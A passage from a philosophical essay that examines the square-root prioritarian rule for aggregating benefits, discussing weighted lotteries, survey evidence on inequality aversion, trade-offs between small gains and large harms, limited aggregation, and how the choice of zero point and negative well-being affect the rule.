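Weighted lotteries can also have awkward results. If a single dose could either save one person's life or cure another's mild headache, few people would want a lottery. Under the square-root rule, if the life is worth a million times as much as the relief, the person with the headache gets the dose about once in a million times. Every ε above zero gives that person some chance, because the weight on a person's gains becomes infinite as their expected benefit approaches zero. Segal could answer that a chance this small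 hardly matters, but it is still hard to see why the person with the headache is owed any chance.

Broome objects to Segal's project at a deeper level. Segal says in a footnote that Broome "clearly disagrees" with some of his conclusions, and the choice between saving five people and saving one shows why. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) rejects all three procedures Kamm considers fair and argues that only tossing a coin is fair. But he thinks you should save the five without tossing a coin, because the greater good of saving them outweighs the unfairness.

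Broome treats fairness and the total good as separate considerations, and his idea of fairness is purely comparative. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes him as saying that people with equal claims have been treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same amount, however small. No formula that always rises with people's benefits can measure fairness in that sense, because it will rank giving everybody the same benefit above giving everybody nothing, even though both are equally fair to people with equal claims.

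Broome offered a lottery with proportional chances as an account of what fairness requires, but Segal treats it as the best choice overall. He can defend this by saying, as he does, that proportional chances are already a compromise between efficiency and equality. He then needs to show that this is the right compromise, and Broome's theory can't be used to show that. If fairness alone calls for chances of 2/3 and 1/3, and the total good also matters, the person who would gain 30 should presumably get more than 2/3, which would mean an ε below 1/2.

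Philosophers also disagree about whether weighted lotteries are fair. *Weighted lotteries in life and death cases* (2007) argues that we should distribute the good of being saved, not the chance of it. That would remove the expected benefits that Segal's derivation relies on. Saunders, in *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, answers this and other criticisms and argues that weighted lotteries remain a possible solution when we can't save everyone.

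### What do people's own judgements imply?

Another way to choose a curve is to ask people how they would trade one person's benefit against another's. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, did this to find out what people want from leaders and assistive robots. Online participants in the United States played a hotel manager who had to serve one drink to two guests. Each participant saw 20 tables showing how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. The researchers then estimated which of four rules best described each participant's choices: the utilitarian sum, maximin, making the guests equally happy, or making one guest as happy as possible.

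In the basic version, maximin best described 83% of the 36 participants, and the utilitarian sum best described only 3%. With a robot as the manager, maximin best described 63% of 35 participants, but the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Another 33 participants imagined being one of the two guests without knowing which. Maximin best described only 48% of them, and when Gates and colleagues fitted a single set of weights to the whole group, the weights were 0.52 for maximin and 0.48 for the sum. Some of them seem to have thought of the choice as a gamble, and one said that "one of us might as well be very happy".

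None of the four rules was a concave sum, so the analysis would have matched anyone who followed the square root to the closest of the four. One table from Gates and colleagues shows how this could happen. The four drinks give the guests benefits of (3, 4), (5, 8), (4, 11) and (2, 12). Maximin picks the second drink, while the utilitarian sum, the square-root rule and the logarithmic rule all pick the third. Within Atkinson's family, only an ε above about 1.5 favours the second. People who choose as maximin would on tables like this one therefore give much more priority to the worse-off than the square root does, although these choices are only about drinks.

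Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, asked about whole lives. Their 300 participants were representative of the UK in age, sex and political affiliation. They read descriptions of five imaginary people, whose life satisfaction they typically rated at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 out of 10. Then, acting as policymakers, they chose between a policy that would give everybody the same kind of life and one that would make some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose. The survey began with a one-in-two chance of the worse life and lowered it in steps, as far as one in a million if necessary, until the participant accepted the unequal policy.

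In the choices that didn't involve death, 87% of participants were averse to inequality. The median participant weighted a loss about four times as heavily as a gain of one step up the list of lives, so they would accept the unequal policy only if no more than about a fifth of people would lose. Most participants were more cautious on behalf of society than about medical risks to themselves, where the median weight was 2.2. Cooper and colleagues found no relationship between aversion to inequality and politics.

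The square-root rule is far less cautious. If everybody is at 6 and a policy would move some people up to 8 and the rest down to 4, the rule gives the loss only about 1.2 times the weight of the gain. It would accept the policy even if 45% of people lost. To give the loss four times the weight at these levels, ε would have to be about 4. Cooper and colleagues don't estimate ε. The figure of 4 depends on which rating counts as zero benefit. If that rating were 2, about where participants in an earlier study placed death, an ε of about 2.5 would be enough.

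The survey may overstate people's aversion to inequality, because people tend to give small probabilities too much weight and the survey used some very small ones. Average life satisfaction in the UK is 7.45. Going by the participants' choices for society, the actual distribution is only as good as one in which everyone is at 6.5 or 5.7, depending on how their answers are combined. That is a loss of 0.9 to 1.8 points. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for a typical degree of overweighting, the loss was at most 0.74. The correction is an extrapolation, since they found no measurements of how people weight probabilities below 1%.

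The estimates from Okun's bucket and the Finnish survey, which ranged from below 1/2 to 3 or more, are about money, so they don't carry over directly to a rule about well-being. If well-being is the square root of income, for instance, the square-root rule for well-being is equivalent to an ε of 3/4 for income.

The surveys about benefits and Segal's islands therefore suggest different values of ε. With an ε of 4 applied to expected benefits, the boat would go to the island with 1,000 people less than once in a hundred trips. Cooper's participants seem very unlikely to accept this, even though their choices between policies imply an ε of about that size. Perhaps no single ε matches what people think about both rescues and distributions.

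If Segal's cases carry more weight, ε should be between 0 and 1. The only argument for exactly 1/2 is that chances should be exactly proportional to benefits. Someone who doesn't accept that premise can still use the square root for convenience, since it is easy to calculate and is halfway between the utilitarian sum and the logarithm on the ε scale, but 0.4 or 0.7 would be just as defensible.

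## Can a few people still be badly harmed so that many gain a little?

Yes, and it would still be possible if ε were 0.4 or 0.7 instead of 1/2. Suppose ten people each have a well-being of 25, and a policy would raise nine of them to 31, a gain of about a quarter, and leave the tenth with nothing. Before the policy, the square roots add up to 10 × 5 = 50. After it, they add up to 9 × √31, or about 50.11, so the policy counts as an improvement under the square-root rule.

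The rule does require larger gains than utilitarianism. The utilitarian sum rises if the nine each gain more than 2.8 units, while the sum of square roots rises only if they each gain more than about 5.9. But both thresholds shrink as the group grows, and in a large enough group almost any gain is enough.

| People at 25, one of whom falls to 0 | Gain the others need under the utilitarian sum | Gain the others need under the square-root rule |
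|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.78 | 5.86 |
| 100 | 0.253 | 0.508 |
| 1,000 | 0.0250 | 0.0501 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000025 | 0.00005 |

Under this objective, small gains to enough people always outweigh one victim's loss. Let D be the amount by which the victim's loss lowers the total, and let d be the amount by which each beneficiary's gain raises it. With n beneficiaries, the total changes by nd − D, which is positive whenever n is greater than D/d. Such an n always exists because D is finite and d is positive.

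The argument relies on equal gains adding up without limit and on D being finite. Under the square-root rule D is always finite, since someone who starts at b can lose at most √b (losses that go below zero are a separate problem). The logarithmic rule treats a fall to exactly zero as an infinite loss, but any smaller fall as a finite one. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden have shown that it is hard to avoid such trade-offs without coming close to maximin.

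There must also be enough people, and each must gain at least d. The minimum gain matters when a fixed amount is divided among more and more people. If one person falls from 25 to 1, the sum of square roots drops by 4. Sharing 40 units among people at 25 can't make up for this, however many people there are, because each unit adds less than 1/10. A utilitarian would accept the trade, since the total gain of 40 is larger than the loss of 24.

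The rule blocks some sacrifices that utilitarians would make because it requires a larger total gain, but it sets no minimum on each person's share of that gain. Dividing the gain among more people makes the sacrifice easier to justify, because the square root curve flattens as one person's benefits grow. If 41 units all went to one person at 25, that person's square root would rise by only 3.1, which is too little to outweigh the victim's loss of 4. If 41 people at 25 got one unit each, the sum of their square roots would rise by about 4.06, which is enough. People who object to small gains outweighing a large loss usually hold the opposite view, that one large gain would be a better reason for imposing the loss than many small ones.

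### How many people does it take?

Under the square-root rule, 41 is the smallest number of beneficiaries whose gains outweigh the victim's loss. The victim's fall from 25 to 1 lowers their square root from 5 to 1, a loss of 4. Each beneficiary gains one unit, which raises their square root from 5 to about 5.099, and 4 divided by 0.099 is about 40.4. A utilitarian would need only 25 such beneficiaries, because the victim loses 24 units.

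The difference between two square roots, √x − √y, equals (x − y)/(√x + √y), and a general formula follows from this. If the victim falls from v to w and each beneficiary rises from s to s + g, the square-root rule multiplies the number of beneficiaries that a utilitarian would need by

(√s + √(s + g)) / (√v + √w).

When everyone starts at the same level and the gains are small, the numerator is about 2√v. If the victim keeps a share k of their original benefit, then w = kv and the denominator is √v × (1 + √k), so the factor is 2/(1 + √k). It is 2 when the victim loses everything, 1.67 when they keep a twenty-fifth, as in the example, 1.33 when they keep a quarter, and close to 1 when they lose little.

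If everyone starts equal and the gains are small, taking square roots therefore at most doubles the number of people who must gain to justify ruining one person. If a utilitarian would sacrifice one person so that a million others could each gain a little, the square-root rule would do so for two million. Larger gains raise the factor a little above two, because the square root gives less weight to each additional unit of gain. In the ten-person case, the factor is 2.11.

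The factor changes much more when the beneficiaries start at a different level from the victim. In this table the victim always falls from 25 to 1 and each beneficiary gains one unit.

| Beneficiaries start at | Number needed under the utilitarian sum | Number needed under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 10 |
| 25 | 25 | 41 |
| 100 | 25 | 81 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 401 |

The richer the beneficiaries already are, the more of them the rule requires to justify harming the victim, but the number is always finite. When the beneficiaries start below about 8.5, the rule requires fewer of them than utilitarianism does. For example, it allows taking 24 units from someone at 25 so that ten people can rise from 1 to 2, even though this lowers the total benefit by 14 and leaves the victim worse off than all ten. A prioritarian may welcome this, since the gains go to people who had almost nothing.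 But somebody who adopts the square-root rule because they dislike utilitarian sacrifices will sometimes have to make sacrifices that a utilitarian would refuse.

### The transmitter room and the dust specks

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave a well-known example of what many people find wrong with reasoning like this. An accident in a television station's transmitter room has crushed Jones's hand, and he is getting very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes, which would interrupt a World Cup match with an hour left. Scanlon thinks they should free him immediately, however many people are watching. On his theory, we test a moral principle by comparing individuals' objections to it. Jones's objection to an hour of shocks is stronger than any one viewer's objection to missing part of the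 match, and the viewers can't add theirs together.

The square-root rule still allows a few people to be badly harmed so that many gain a little. Jones's hour of agony lowers the total by a finite amount, and interrupting each viewer lowers it by a much smaller amount, so if the audience is large enough, the rule favors leaving Jones in agony.

In 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, posed a case with far larger numbers. He asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye. That number is a tower of exponents made of more than seven trillion 3s, and he stipulated that the specks have no further effects. He thinks the specks are worse. Paul Gowder objected that utilitarianism and the preference for the specks over the torture both depend on intuition. Yudkowsky discusses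 this objection in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*. Gowder's point seems fair, because neither side can then dismiss the other merely for relying on intuition.

Critics of utilitarianism still bring up this case. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, a blog post by Bentham's Bulldog (2026), defends the utilitarian answer against them. But anyone who counts that answer against utilitarianism should count it against the square-root rule too. Suppose that everyone starts at 10,000, torture would take one person to 0, and each speck would lower one person's level by a thousandth of a unit. Ten million specks are then as bad as the torture under utilitarianism, and twenty million under the square-root rule. Both numbers are tiny compared with 3^^^3, so both rules choose the torture.

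Philosophers often explain what is wrong here by appealing to the separateness of persons. It can make sense to put up with a painful hour at the dentist for many small comforts later, because the same person gets both. In the transmitter room, no one experiences the combined enjoyment of a million viewers that is weighed against Jones's suffering. Rawls complained that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", because utilitarians choose for a society the way one person chooses for a single life.

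The square-root rule partly answers this complaint, because it takes account of how benefits are divided between people. The worse off Jones is, the more a further loss to him counts. But the rule still adds the result to everyone else's, and Scanlon objects to the adding. A large enough audience can still outweigh Jones's pain, although giving his pain more weight means the audience has to be bigger.

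The rule also makes no distinction between harming someone and failing to help them, because Σ√b gives each outcome the same score whatever the starting point. In the reverse of the ten-person case, nine people are at 31, one is at 0, and a policy would bring all ten to 25. The rule rejects this policy because 50.11 is more than 50, which is also why it approved the original one. Following the rule in the original case means ruining someone so that nine others can have a little more. In the reverse case, it means that nine well-off people don't give up 6 units each to rescue someone who has nothing. Many people would object to both but consider the first much worse.

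A supporter could reply that the rule only ranks outcomes, and that some ways of bringing about a better outcome are still wrong. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) describes philosophers who take this position about killing one person to cure a vast number of headaches. They can agree that the world without the headaches would be better and still hold that nobody may kill to bring it about.

But Norcross also gives a case in which a ban on killing would make no difference. Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of minor headaches in a nearby town. On his way to the station he sees a baby drowning in a pond. He could easily rescue it, but he would then miss his train and arrive too late to spare the town an hour of headaches. Fred wouldn't be killing the baby by leaving it to drown, but it is about as hard to believe that enough headaches could justify leaving it as that they could justify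 a killing. A restriction on harming would therefore deal with the first version of the ten-person case, but not with Fred or with Jones in the transmitter room.

### Headaches, lives and speed limits

Norcross thinks that enough headaches can outweigh a life, and that most of us already accept something very similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would almost certainly save many lives in the United States every year. Higher limits mainly provide convenience, yet most people don't believe that the country is obliged to lower them. Norcross asks how accepting deaths for convenience differs from accepting a death to cure headaches.

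Norcross considers the obvious differences between the road deaths and the headache case and rejects each as a reason to judge them differently. One is that nobody can say which road deaths a lower speed limit would have prevented. But if a governor bombed New York after a disaster had killed almost everyone there, killing the survivors would be wrong even if nobody ever found out who they were. Another is that the road deaths are only very likely, while the death in the headache case is certain. Norcross replies that the headache case would hardly seem better if the victim had to play Russian roulette with a revolver that had a thousand chambers, only one of them empty.

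Norcross argues that we can treat higher speed limits as a special case, because they merely let people die or because nobody intends the deaths, only if killing one person is worse than letting any number of people die. Otherwise, if gains in convenience can justify letting someone die, proportionately larger gains can justify killing someone. He imagines a sharpshooter who can stop a bomb from destroying all life on Earth only by shooting a man who has wandered into range of its trigger. Shooting the man can't be worse than letting everyone die, including him.

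Norcross's replies are less convincing on shared benefits and risks. Most people on the roads gain from a higher speed limit and run a small risk in return. Norcross points out that this isn't true of every victim, since some are children and others die from the pollution that faster driving causes. But a policy can still be in nearly everybody's interest before anyone knows who will be harmed. A pill that cured headaches and killed one user in a billion would be like this, and few people would refuse to take it. It is harder to accept the death of one particular person who had nothing to gain. If people end up with the same benefits in both cases, the sum of the square roots is also the same, so the rule ranks the cases equally unless we apply it to people's prospects instead of outcomes. Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, also finds Norcross's analogy dubious.

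In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross uses risk in a different way. He thinks one death is better than a one-in-a-million risk of dying for each of five million people, from which we would expect five deaths. He also thinks it is better for five million people to run that risk than to all have moderate headaches for 24 hours. It follows that one death is better than five million such headaches.

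The second premise fits how people behave, since they often take small risks for comfort. Anyone who compares complaints one at a time could reject the first premise, because someone facing a one-in-a-million risk of death has a tiny complaint compared with someone facing certain death. But they would then have to save the one person and accept about five other deaths, which looks worse than what they were trying to avoid.

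### Small steps and repeated choices

The main argument in *Comparing Harms* is a chain of comparisons that doesn't depend on risk or speed limits. A mild ankle sprain is worse than a mild headache, but one person's sprain is surely better than headaches for billions. Similarly, enough sprains are worse than one broken ankle, and the chain continues through worse injuries up to some kind of mutilation, enough of which is worse than one death. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then one death is better than some finite number of headaches.

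Someone who wants to resist this conclusion can deny one of the steps. Norcross thinks the step involving death is the most likely to fail, but then one death would have to be worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe. Someone could instead give up transitivity. Norcross illustrates the problem with a runaway trolley whose driver can choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death, then whatever the driver picks, another option would have been better.

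Carlson argues that the main argument relies on a false assumption. The argument's chain of harms might never reach death, even if there is always a next step. For example, harms with a badness of 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on get worse at every step but never reach 1. The square-root rule avoids this problem because it gives every harm a finite size, and enough small harms always exceed a large one. Its supporters don't need the chain to work out what the rule implies, but they can use the chain to make the implication easier to accept.

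Norcross also doubts our intuitions about very large numbers. Larry Temkin described a series of lives, the first of which contains two years of excruciating torture. Each later life contains a slightly milder pain that lasts twice as long as the one before, and the last contains only the discomfort of a hangnail. Temkin thinks each life is worse than the one before it, yet the last is better than the first. With 25 lives in the series, Norcross calculates, the hangnail lasts more than 32 million years. Two years out of 32 million is equivalent to 2.6 minutes in an eighty-year life, and he doesn't trust anyone's immediate reaction to such a comparison.

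This is a good reason for caution about 3^^^3 dust specks, but it doesn't defend the square-root rule in cases with smaller groups, because anyone can picture ten people, or 41. Temkin's series also takes place within one life, so the same person has the hangnail and avoids the torture.

A comment in the LessWrong discussion *Seq Rerun Torture vs Dust Specks* contains a neater argument, with a trillion people at different levels of pain. It also works with six people. Alice is at 5, and the others are at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the others lose one unit each, they end up at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and Alice stays at 5. If Alice loses five units instead, she ends up at 0 and the others stay at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Both outcomes contain one person at each level from 0 to 5, so any rule that doesn't depend on who is at which level has to rank them equally. This applies even to maximin, which doesn't add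 benefits.

So one large loss can't always be worse than many small ones, unless it matters who suffers them. But the example depends on people starting at very different levels. One of the small losses takes somebody from 1 to nothing, so there is a person at the bottom either way. In the transmitter room only Jones is in agony, and in the ten-person case everybody starts at 25, so this argument doesn't justify what the rule does in either case.

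The best argument for adding up small losses comes from repeated choices. Suppose 1,000 people are all at 25, and each of 1,000 decisions imposes either a loss of 5 on one person or a loss of 0.01 on everyone. A different person faces the large loss each time. If we always choose the small losses, everyone ends up at 15. If we always choose the large loss, everyone suffers it once and ends up at 20, which is better for every person. The square-root rule correctly favors the large loss each time, because one person's fall from 25 to 20 lowers the sum of square roots by 0.53, while a thousand losses of 0.01 lower it by at least 1.

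A society makes many decisions like these, about roads, taxes and public health, so this is an important point in the rule's favour. But it works because the large losses fall on different people and each person also gains from the other 999 decisions. When the same people lose every time, or when the loss is death, later decisions don't compensate the victims. The argument therefore supports accepting moderate, widely shared losses much more than it supports ruining the tenth person for the sake of the other nine.

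### Leaving small claims out of the sum

Many people want to add up some benefits but not others, a view philosophers call limited or partial aggregation. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, starts from two common judgements. We ought to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than one person from death, but we ought to save one person from death rather than any number from a very minor harm. He argues that a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims explains both.

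*On Limited Aggregation* (Tomlin, 2017) explains how the principle works. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. The claim is stronger the more the person would gain and the worse off they would be without help. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim on the other side. We then add up the relevant claims on each side, weighted by strength, and help the side with the greater total.

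The square root gives priority to people who are worse off, as does the idea that their claims are stronger. We can therefore measure the strength of a claim by the change in the person's square root, and use relevance to decide which claims to include in the sum. Suppose a claim counts only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. The person who would fall from 25 to 1 has a claim of 4, and each person who would gain one unit has a claim of 0.099. The smaller claims are then excluded, whether there are 41 of them or 41 million.

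The filter helps less in the ten-person case. The victim's claim is 5 and each of the other nine has a claim of 0.57, just over a tenth of the victim's, so all nine count and the policy still passes. Raising the threshold to a fifth would block the policy, but it would also exclude the claims of people who could rise from 25 to 35, so no number of them could outweigh one person's ruin.

In *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, Voorhoeve (2017) explains why a weak claim might count against a moderate one but not against a strong one. He proposes that we count a person's claim only if we could sympathize with their wish to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. We might sympathize with someone who would rather avoid paraplegia than save a stranger's life, but not with someone who would rather avoid a headache than save a stranger's life. He bases this on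 sympathy with each person taken separately and on respect for whoever has the most at stake. In *Partial Aggregation*, Kneer and Viehoff ran three experiments with 383 participants and found that the intuitions behind such views are widespread.

Limited aggregation runs into trouble when several kinds of claim compete at once. Horton (2018), in *Always Aggregate*, presented what he considers a fatal dilemma for it. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, explains the dilemma with hospital wards. Hart supposes that one death is as bad as two cases of paraplegia, four lost limbs or eight lost fingers. Lost fingers count against lost limbs and paraplegia, but not against death.

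A hospital can send its resources to only one of two wards. Ward A has one dying patient, and Ward B has 1,000 patients who will each lose a finger. Lost fingers don't count against a death, so the hospital chooses Ward A. Then 100 patients facing paraplegia arrive in Ward A, and five who will each lose a limb arrive in Ward B. Some versions of limited aggregation now match the five limbs against the death and the 1,000 fingers against the paraplegia. Ward B wins both comparisons, so the hospital switches to Ward B, even though Ward A's new patients outnumber Ward B's and face worse harm. Hart agrees with Horton that no acceptable view can have this result.

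A view that stays with Ward A has a different problem. If the hospital considered the groups in separate pairs, it would save the five limbs rather than prevent the death, and save the 1,000 fingers rather than prevent the 100 cases of paraplegia. Yet the view favors Ward A, which combines the two groups that lose these comparisons, over the ward that combines the two that win. Hart shows that every version of limited aggregation has results like this. If the hospital instead compared the death with the fingers and the paraplegia with the limbs, it would prevent the death and the paraplegia, so its choice depends on how it pairs the groups.

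Hart doesn't find this devastating, because the value of a combination often differs from the value of its parts. A bookend is worth more with its partner, and the best eleven footballers may not make the best team. In the same way, a claim to keep a finger may lose its force when a life is at stake. Hart credits Bastian Steuwer with an earlier, similar reply, but thinks it leaves unexplained when combining groups can change the result. Hart's reply makes limited aggregation coherent, though it may not persuade anyone who wasn't already inclined to accept it. We can see why a bookend needs its partner, but opponents of limited aggregation deny that a finger matters less because someone else is dying.

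The square-root rule avoids both problems because it is strongly separable. If two changes affect different people and each raises the total, making both raises it too. But because everyone's benefit always counts, the rule has to let enough lost fingers outweigh a lost life. Hart points out elsewhere that views that always aggregate would leave Jones in the transmitter room even if the viewers faced only fleeting itches or mildly uncomfortable thoughts.

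Horton (2020), in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, goes further and argues from cases of risk that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, replies that risk isn't essential, because parallel arguments apply when people know all the consequences and make several decisions. For example, when the thousand people face a thousand decisions under limited aggregation, the losses of 0.01 never count, and everyone ends up at 15 instead of 20. Wu rejects the principles about choices over time that turn such results into an objection, partly because they rest on an assumption he finds odd.

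Supporters of limited aggregation could instead judge the whole series at once. Everyone's total loss would then be either 5 or 10, so everyone would have a claim to the smaller loss. But this works only if someone can foresee the later decisions and make them all together, and hospitals and governments usually have to decide as cases arise.

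## What counts as zero benefit, and who is counted?

The calculations so far have assumed which level of benefit counts as zero and which people are in the sum. The square-root rule is sensitive to both. Moving zero adds the same amount to everyone's benefit or subtracts it, and this can change the ranking in favor of either outcome. For example, (1, 9) and (4, 4) both score 4, so they tie. If we add 10 to every number, the unequal outcome wins by about 7.68 to 7.48. If we subtract 1 from every number, the equal outcome wins by about 3.46 to 2.83.

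The utilitarian sum and maximin don't have this problem when the number of people is fixed, because adding 10 to everybody's benefit raises every outcome's score by the same amount. Under the square-root rule, where zero is set affects how much priority the worse-off get. The table shows how moving zero changes the tenfold priority that someone at 1 has over someone at 100.

| Amount added to everyone's benefit | Weight on a small gain to the worse-off person, relative to the better-off one |
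|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 |

In the last row, the rule is almost utilitarian. How egalitarian the square-root rule is therefore depends on which life counts as having zero benefit.

### Changing the unit and moving the zero

Changing the unit multiplies everyone's benefit by the same number, which doesn't change how the sum of square roots ranks outcomes. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, compares two made-up units of well-being, the util and the shmutil, and says it would be ridiculous if which outcome is better depended on the unit we used.

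Many concave curves fail this test. For example, if we add up log(1 + b) instead of √b, the outcomes (0, 8) and (2, 2) tie. If we record the same well-being in units a tenth of the size, they become (0, 80) and (20, 20), and the equal outcome scores higher. When the number of people is fixed, the only prioritarian rules that pass are those in Atkinson's family, which includes the square root. Nebel says this is why the legal scholar Matthew Adler prefers that family. Adler's book *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* is the fullest defence of prioritarianism as a guide to policy. Its core idea, according to Voorhoeve (2013, *Matthew D. Adler*), is that large-scale public policies should maximize the expected value of a prioritarian social welfare function.

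Passing the test requires a meaningful zero. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, say that well-being numbers must be "zeroed out" before anyone puts them into an Atkinson formula. This produces a ratio scale, on which it makes sense to say that one person is twice as well off as another. The square-root rule needs a ratio scale that applies across people, which Nebel, in later work, calls the strongest kind of scale on which anyone could plausibly measure welfare.

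An exponential curve has the opposite weakness. If each person contributes −e^(−κb), where κ is a positive constant, adding 10 to everyone's benefit multiplies every score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But changing the unit can alter the ranking unless we adjust κ to match. Blackorby and Donaldson (1982), in *Ratio-Scale and Translation-Scale Full Interpersonal Comparability without Domain Restrictions*, studied which social welfare functions are admissible on each of these two kinds of scale. With κ = 0.1, the weight on a person's gains doubles with about every seven units of benefit they lose, whether they drop from 1,007 to 1,000 or from 7 to 0. Replacing the square root with this rule would suit someone who cares about absolute differences in well-being and not about ratios.

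### Levels or gains?

Benefits can be levels of well-being or gains from a baseline, and the choice determines who gets priority. Suppose a charity has 10 units of benefit to share between a poor person whose well-being is 4 and a rich person whose well-being is 100. If benefits are levels, the charity should give all 10 units to the poor person, which scores √14 + √100, or about 13.74. Giving them 5 each would score about 13.25.

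If benefits are gains, both people start at zero, and the charity should give them 5 each. That scores 2 × √5, or about 4.47, compared with 3.16 for giving all 10 to the poor person. A gain of 5 counts the same whoever gets it, so if the charity could give either 5 units to the rich person or 4 to the poor one, it should choose the rich person. The extra weight goes to whoever has gained least from this decision, however well off they already are.

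In both Segal's lotteries and the bank loans that Chen and Hooker studied, the benefits are gains. Counting only gains can make sense when the rest of someone's life is none of the decision-maker's business. For example, a hospital with one organ to give shouldn't ask which patient has the happier marriage. But a rule about gains isn't prioritarian in Parfit's sense, because he ties priority to people's absolute levels of well-being, as do Adler and Norheim (2022) in *Prioritarianism in Practice*. An argument for helping the worse-off therefore doesn't automatically support adding up the square roots of gains.

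Scores based on gains also depend on where one decision ends and the next begins. A gain of 100 adds 10 to the total, but two gains of 50 add about 14.1 if the baseline moves up after the first. An agency could raise its score by giving the same help in instalments.

It is also hard to find a fair baseline. Measuring from what people would have if nothing were done, the obvious choice, preserves the advantages they already hold. Suppose two people will have 12 units between them if they cooperate, but one would have 4 and the other nothing if they don't. If the square-root rule is applied to their gains, it splits the extra 8 units equally, and they end up with 8 and 4. If it is applied to the total each person ends up with, they get 6 each.

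Bargaining theory has the same problem, because it measures gains from what each side would get without a deal. One possible baseline is the most that each person could guarantee themselves whatever everyone else did. For a whole society this baseline would be very low, since everyone else could devote themselves to making one person's life as bad as possible. Everybody's gains would then be large, and the square-root rule would treat them almost as a utilitarian does, as in the last row of the table.

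Another possible baseline is a world in which nobody exists. But if even one person would prefer that world to every alternative, their benefit is always negative, and negative numbers have no real square root.

### People below zero

Levels of well-being can be negative too. Nebel describes the standard approach in population ethics, which sets zero at a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worth not living. A life of unrelieved suffering would then be below zero. If even one person would have such a life whichever option we chose, the sum of square roots would be undefined for every option, so the rule couldn't compare them.

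The rule's supporters could limit it to choices in which everyone's life is worth living. Nebel replies that this would rule out every real choice, because we can never be certain that nobody in a society has or will have a life below zero. We would need another rule for the remaining cases, and he asks why we shouldn't then use that rule for everything.

Mirroring the curve for negative benefits, so that someone at −b contributes −√b, reverses the priority for the worst-off, because the total is then higher when harm is concentrated in as few people as possible. One person at −100 scores −10, while a hundred people at −1 score −100 together, although the total suffering is the same. The mirrored rule even ranks one person at −9,000, which scores about −95, above a hundred people at −1.

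Relieving harm has the same problem. Raising someone from −100 to −99 adds about 0.05 to the mirrored total, while raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1. The rule would therefore give a one-unit improvement to one person with a neutral life before giving the same improvement to each of 19 people in agony. Cousins (2023) gives the general condition in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*. When we minimise the sum of people's harms, each raised to the same power, the exponent has to be above 1 to favour sharing the harm equally. The square root's exponent is 1/2. With squares, one person at 100 units of harm would count as 10,000 and a hundred people at one unit each would count as 100 in total, so the worst-off person would get priority, as a prioritarian wants.

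Counting benefits below zero as zero is no better. Pushing someone from −1 to −1,000 wouldn't lower the total, so the smallest benefit to anybody else would justify it.

We could instead move zero down to the worst possible life, so that nobody can be below it. Nebel doubts that there is a worst possible life, because for any terrible life we can imagine one with much more suffering. Even if there is one, it may be far below a neutral life. If it is 10,000 units below, people at 0 and 100 move to 10,000 and 10,100, and the worse-off person's gains get only 0.5% more weight than the better-off person's. The rule could then include lives of agony, but it would give almost no priority to the poor over the rich.

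Adler and Treich mention another possibility, which is to reset zero for each decision at the lowest level that anyone could end up with. Nebel uses an example to show what goes wrong. Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can either benefit them both by 1 unit or benefit Bob alone by 3. With zero at the lowest available level, the outcomes are (1, 1) and (0, 3), and the square-root rule helps both people. Now suppose we could also make both of them 100 units worse off. Nobody would choose that, but it moves the zero. The first two outcomes become (101, 101) and (100, 103), and the rule now helps only Bob, so anyone who could add pointless options to the list could manipulate the decision.

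The last resort is to use a different curve below zero. To give more priority to people further down, that curve would have to be steeper than the square root is at zero, which is impossible because the square root is vertical there. We would have to change the curve above zero as well, for instance to √(b + 1) − 1, which has a slope of 1/2 at zero and can keep getting steeper below it. But such a curve is no longer in Atkinson's family, and the rankings it produces depend on the unit in which benefits are measured.

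Nebel proves that every repair of this kind has that drawback. The proof starts with four people at zero. If small losses can be outweighed, there is some loss w that exactly cancels a gain of 1, so (1, −w, 0, 0) is as good as (0, 0, 0, 0). If the unit doesn't matter, we can double the numbers, so (2, −2w, 0, 0) is also as good as four zeros. Moving one unit from the first person to the third, and w units from the fourth to the second, narrows two gaps without changing the total. For a prioritarian, the result, (1, −w, 1, −w), must therefore be better than four zeros. But it is also the original exchange carried out twice, with different people, so it must be as good as four zeros. This is a contradiction, so no prioritarian rule can both be independent of the unit and cover people on both sides of zero.

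Nebel rejects the demand that rules out other curves, because he thinks it confuses a change of unit with a real change in how well off people are. If we apply the rule to quantities such as 2 utils rather than bare numbers such as 2, we can convert every quantity and constant in the formula when the unit changes, as a physicist converts grams to kilograms. Doubling everyone's well-being would then be a real change, and a rule could reasonably respond to it. If he is right, prioritarians can choose a curve that works below zero, and the main technical argument for the square root's family fails.

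### When the number of people can change

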